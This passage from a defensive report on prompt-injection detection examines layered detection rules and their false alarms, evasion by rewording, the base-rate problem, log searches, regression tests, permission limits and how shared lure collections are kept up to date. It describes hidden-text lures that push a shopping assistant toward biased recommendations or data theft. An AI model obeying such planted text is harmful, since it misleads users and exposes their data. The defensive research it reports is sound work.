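The keyword lines match a word that could refer to an AI system and a word for choosing something. The semantic line compares the passage with a short description and matches if the similarity reaches 0.6. The next line asks a language model a question. The condition requires both keywords, plus a match from either the semantic comparison or the model.

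A buying guide that says AI assistants tend to recommend the largest seller could easily trigger this rule, because it contains both keywords and its meaning is close. A security article that quotes the hidden passage would probably match too. The model might correctly recognise that the passage is quoted, but the semantic match alone satisfies the condition. In an operator's own logs, the rule could also flag a legitimate system prompt that tells the assistant to prefer certain suppliers.

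Changing "or" to "and" would remove many of these false alarms, because an alarm would then require the model to flag the text too. It would also let the model prevent any alarm by not flagging the text, which may have been written to mislead it.

The rule can also miss real attacks. A request to "put Seller A first" contains none of the words for choosing, so the rule doesn't flag it, whatever the other checks find. dogesec's post reproduces a PromptIntel rule with the same weakness. That rule is meant to find requests for code that runs commands received over a network. Its similarity threshold is only 0.2, but it always requires the word "socket", so a paraphrase without that word gets past all three layers. Combining the methods makes a rule robust to rewording only if its condition doesn't require particular words.

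Even a very accurate rule can produce mostly false alarms because injections are so rare. Suppose a rule catches 90% of injections and wrongly flags one harmless page in a thousand. At the web survey's rate of 8 injected pages per million, it would correctly flag about 7 pages in a million and raise about 1,000 false alarms. If 87% of the correct flags but only 1% of the false alarms involve hidden text, a defender who reviews only hidden-text alarms would have about 6 injected pages and 10 harmless ones to check, which one person can do in an afternoon.

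Speed is another reason to use several layers. Nova Hunting's *Nova-tracer Skill* gives approximate times of 1 millisecond for keywords, 50 milliseconds for similarity and 500 to 2,000 milliseconds for a model's judgement. Checking a million passages one at a time would take about 17 minutes with keywords, 14 hours with similarity and 6 to 23 days with a model. If keywords first reduced the million to 10,000, the model would need about 1.5 to 5.5 hours, but it would never check anything the keywords missed.

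A new rule should at first record matches without blocking them. Cloudflare recommends this for its own injection scores, and suggests combining the scores with other signals, such as whether a visitor is probably a bot. Bot detection is useful against direct injection but less useful against indirect injection, because the visitor may be an ordinary customer who unknowingly asks an assistant to open a page containing an attack.

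### Blocking, searching logs, testing and permissions

Knowing the carrier lets a developer block injections without recognising their wording. An agent that summarises articles rarely needs HTML comments or unusual HTTP headers, so its developer can remove them before the model reads the page. The developer needs to remove the hidden text as well as the tags around it, because models in the web replay complied more often with plain text than with full HTML. But removing all text that visitors can't see would also remove useful material, such as descriptions of images.

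Reports can also help operators find past attacks. CraftedSignal's *Detection of Potential Prompt Injection in AWS Bedrock Claude* explains how to search the logs of Claude models on Amazon's Bedrock service for phrases that may indicate prompt injection. It treats a match as a reason to investigate rather than a reliable alert, because people also use these phrases in role-play and ordinary prompt writing. An analyst then checks whether the phrase came from untrusted input or a system prompt, and whether someone kept trying after the model refused.

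Operators can search their logs for signs of a reported attack only if they had already turned on logging. A distinctive external address is a better first search term than a common phrase.

A regression test checks that a change to a system hasn't brought back an old problem. A developer can make one from a reported lure by saving the page, the user's request and the expected safe result, then running the test after every update. The test set also needs harmless pages, because otherwise a filter that blocks everything would get a perfect score.

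Google extends this by generating variants of each new attack. Gavish explains that the company uses some of them to train its defences and keeps others for testing. It then runs simulated attacks on products such as Gmail with and without a new defence. Staff can also quickly block a known attack text with a search pattern while they work on a broader fix.

If a developer splits 100 rewordings of one lure between the training and test sets, a good result may only show that the defence recognises that lure. Keeping all rewordings of a lure in the same set makes the test harder and more informative. Gavish doesn't say whether Google does this.

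Field reports can also help a company decide which permissions to remove. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) describes two rules of thumb. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" allows an agent at most two of these unless a person approves its actions.

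The shop.example assistant had all three. Restricting it to a list of approved addresses would make theft much harder while still letting it compare kettles. The restriction would not stop the biased recommendation, which requires only the ability to write an answer. To counter that, the operator could compare several sources or remove hidden text.

### Keeping a shared collection useful

A collection becomes less reliable unless somebody maintains it. Rules written for known templates will keep finding those templates, so a rising number of matches doesn't show that the rules can recognise new attacks. A fairer test is to write the rules using reports from before a certain date and try them on later ones. Somebody should also review a sample of text that no rule flagged, to look for attacks the rules missed.

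Another weakness of public test sets is that their contents can end up in a model's training data. The model may then resist the published wording without getting better at resisting injections in general. To avoid this, developers can keep some recently found injections private for testing, or write new variants after training ends. An old public test still has some value, since failing it reveals a problem the developer should have known about.

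Entries also go out of date. About a third of the injections that the web survey found in ordinary page elements were gone three months later. A domain may get a new owner, who could then find it on blocklists. STIX indicators can have an end date, but the conversion in dogesec's post sets only a start date. Maintainers of a collection should check live addresses regularly and retire those that no longer contain a lure. They can keep the wording for testing, marked as historical.

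Copies of a rule set also go out of date. *skill-veil-core 0.2.0*, the core library of another scanner, downloads the NOVA rules when a user installs it. A user who doesn't update the rules later may never receive a correction to a bad one.

Open collections are also vulnerable to false submissions. Someone could report a competitor's page as malicious, or submit a rule so broad that defenders start to ignore its alarms. If only a few people rate entries, a small group could change the scores that Filigran's connector calculates. A maintainer can test a new rule on a large set of harmless pages before distributing it, and can ask for a stored copy of a page before listing its address. Site owners need a way to dispute an entry.

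Duplicate reports can distort a collection even when everyone is honest. FLARE-AI makes it easy to send one report to several databases, so somebody who later combines those databases could count it several times. Maintainers can use the report's identifier to find these copies if every database keeps it. Two people who independently report the same page will have different identifiers, so maintainers should also compare addresses, templates and dates. Linking the extra reports to one entry avoids inflating the count and keeps evidence about how long a lure was live, which would be lost if they were deleted.

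### Does sharing reduce harm?

No published study appears to measure whether sharing field observations reduces harm from prompt injection. The available evidence concerns earlier steps, such as whether people can report an attack or whether a filter detects it.

Gavish says Google's training has made attacks on Gemini less successful, but gives no success rates. Google's catalogue combines public reports with attacks from its own testers, so we can't credit the improvement to sharing. McHugh cites a study in which GPT-5 detected 78.0% of jailbreaks when its prompt included a taxonomy of techniques, compared with 65.9% without one. This suggests that organised knowledge of attack techniques can improve detection, though the study covered jailbreaks rather than prompt injection and didn't measure harm.

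Longpre and colleagues cite research showing that companies release fixes for ordinary software sooner when flaws are disclosed. This may not hold for prompt injection, because a patch can close a specific software flaw, but an attacker can often reword an injection to get around a fix. The researchers tested early versions of FLARE-AI with people who used it to report real flaws, but left measuring its effect on reporting rates and response times to future work.

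Public incident counts don't settle the question either. For the 2026 edition of its list of risks, OWASP gave a quarter of the weight to data from 6,639 incidents. Few of these involved prompt injection, but it still ranked first. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect", in which companies block so many attacks that few reach public databases. The low count could also mean that most attacks fail on their own or that victims don't notice them. Even if defences are responsible, the count can't show whether shared reports improved them.

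A staggered release would provide better evidence. A collection could give new entries to a randomly chosen half of its members immediately and to the rest a month later, then compare how often each group's agents complied with lures. The staggered release should exclude urgent threats, which everyone needs to know about at once.

Such a trial would have to be very large. Suppose agents comply with 1.6% of the lures they read, as in the web replay, and sharing halves that rate. By the usual statistical standards, the trial would need about 2,900 independent encounters with a lure in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If one page in every 125,000 contained a lure, as in the web survey, each group would need roughly 360 million page visits. Few operators have that much traffic. A smaller trial could measure how quickly members find a lure in their logs or get it removed,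 which would at least show whether they act on the reports.
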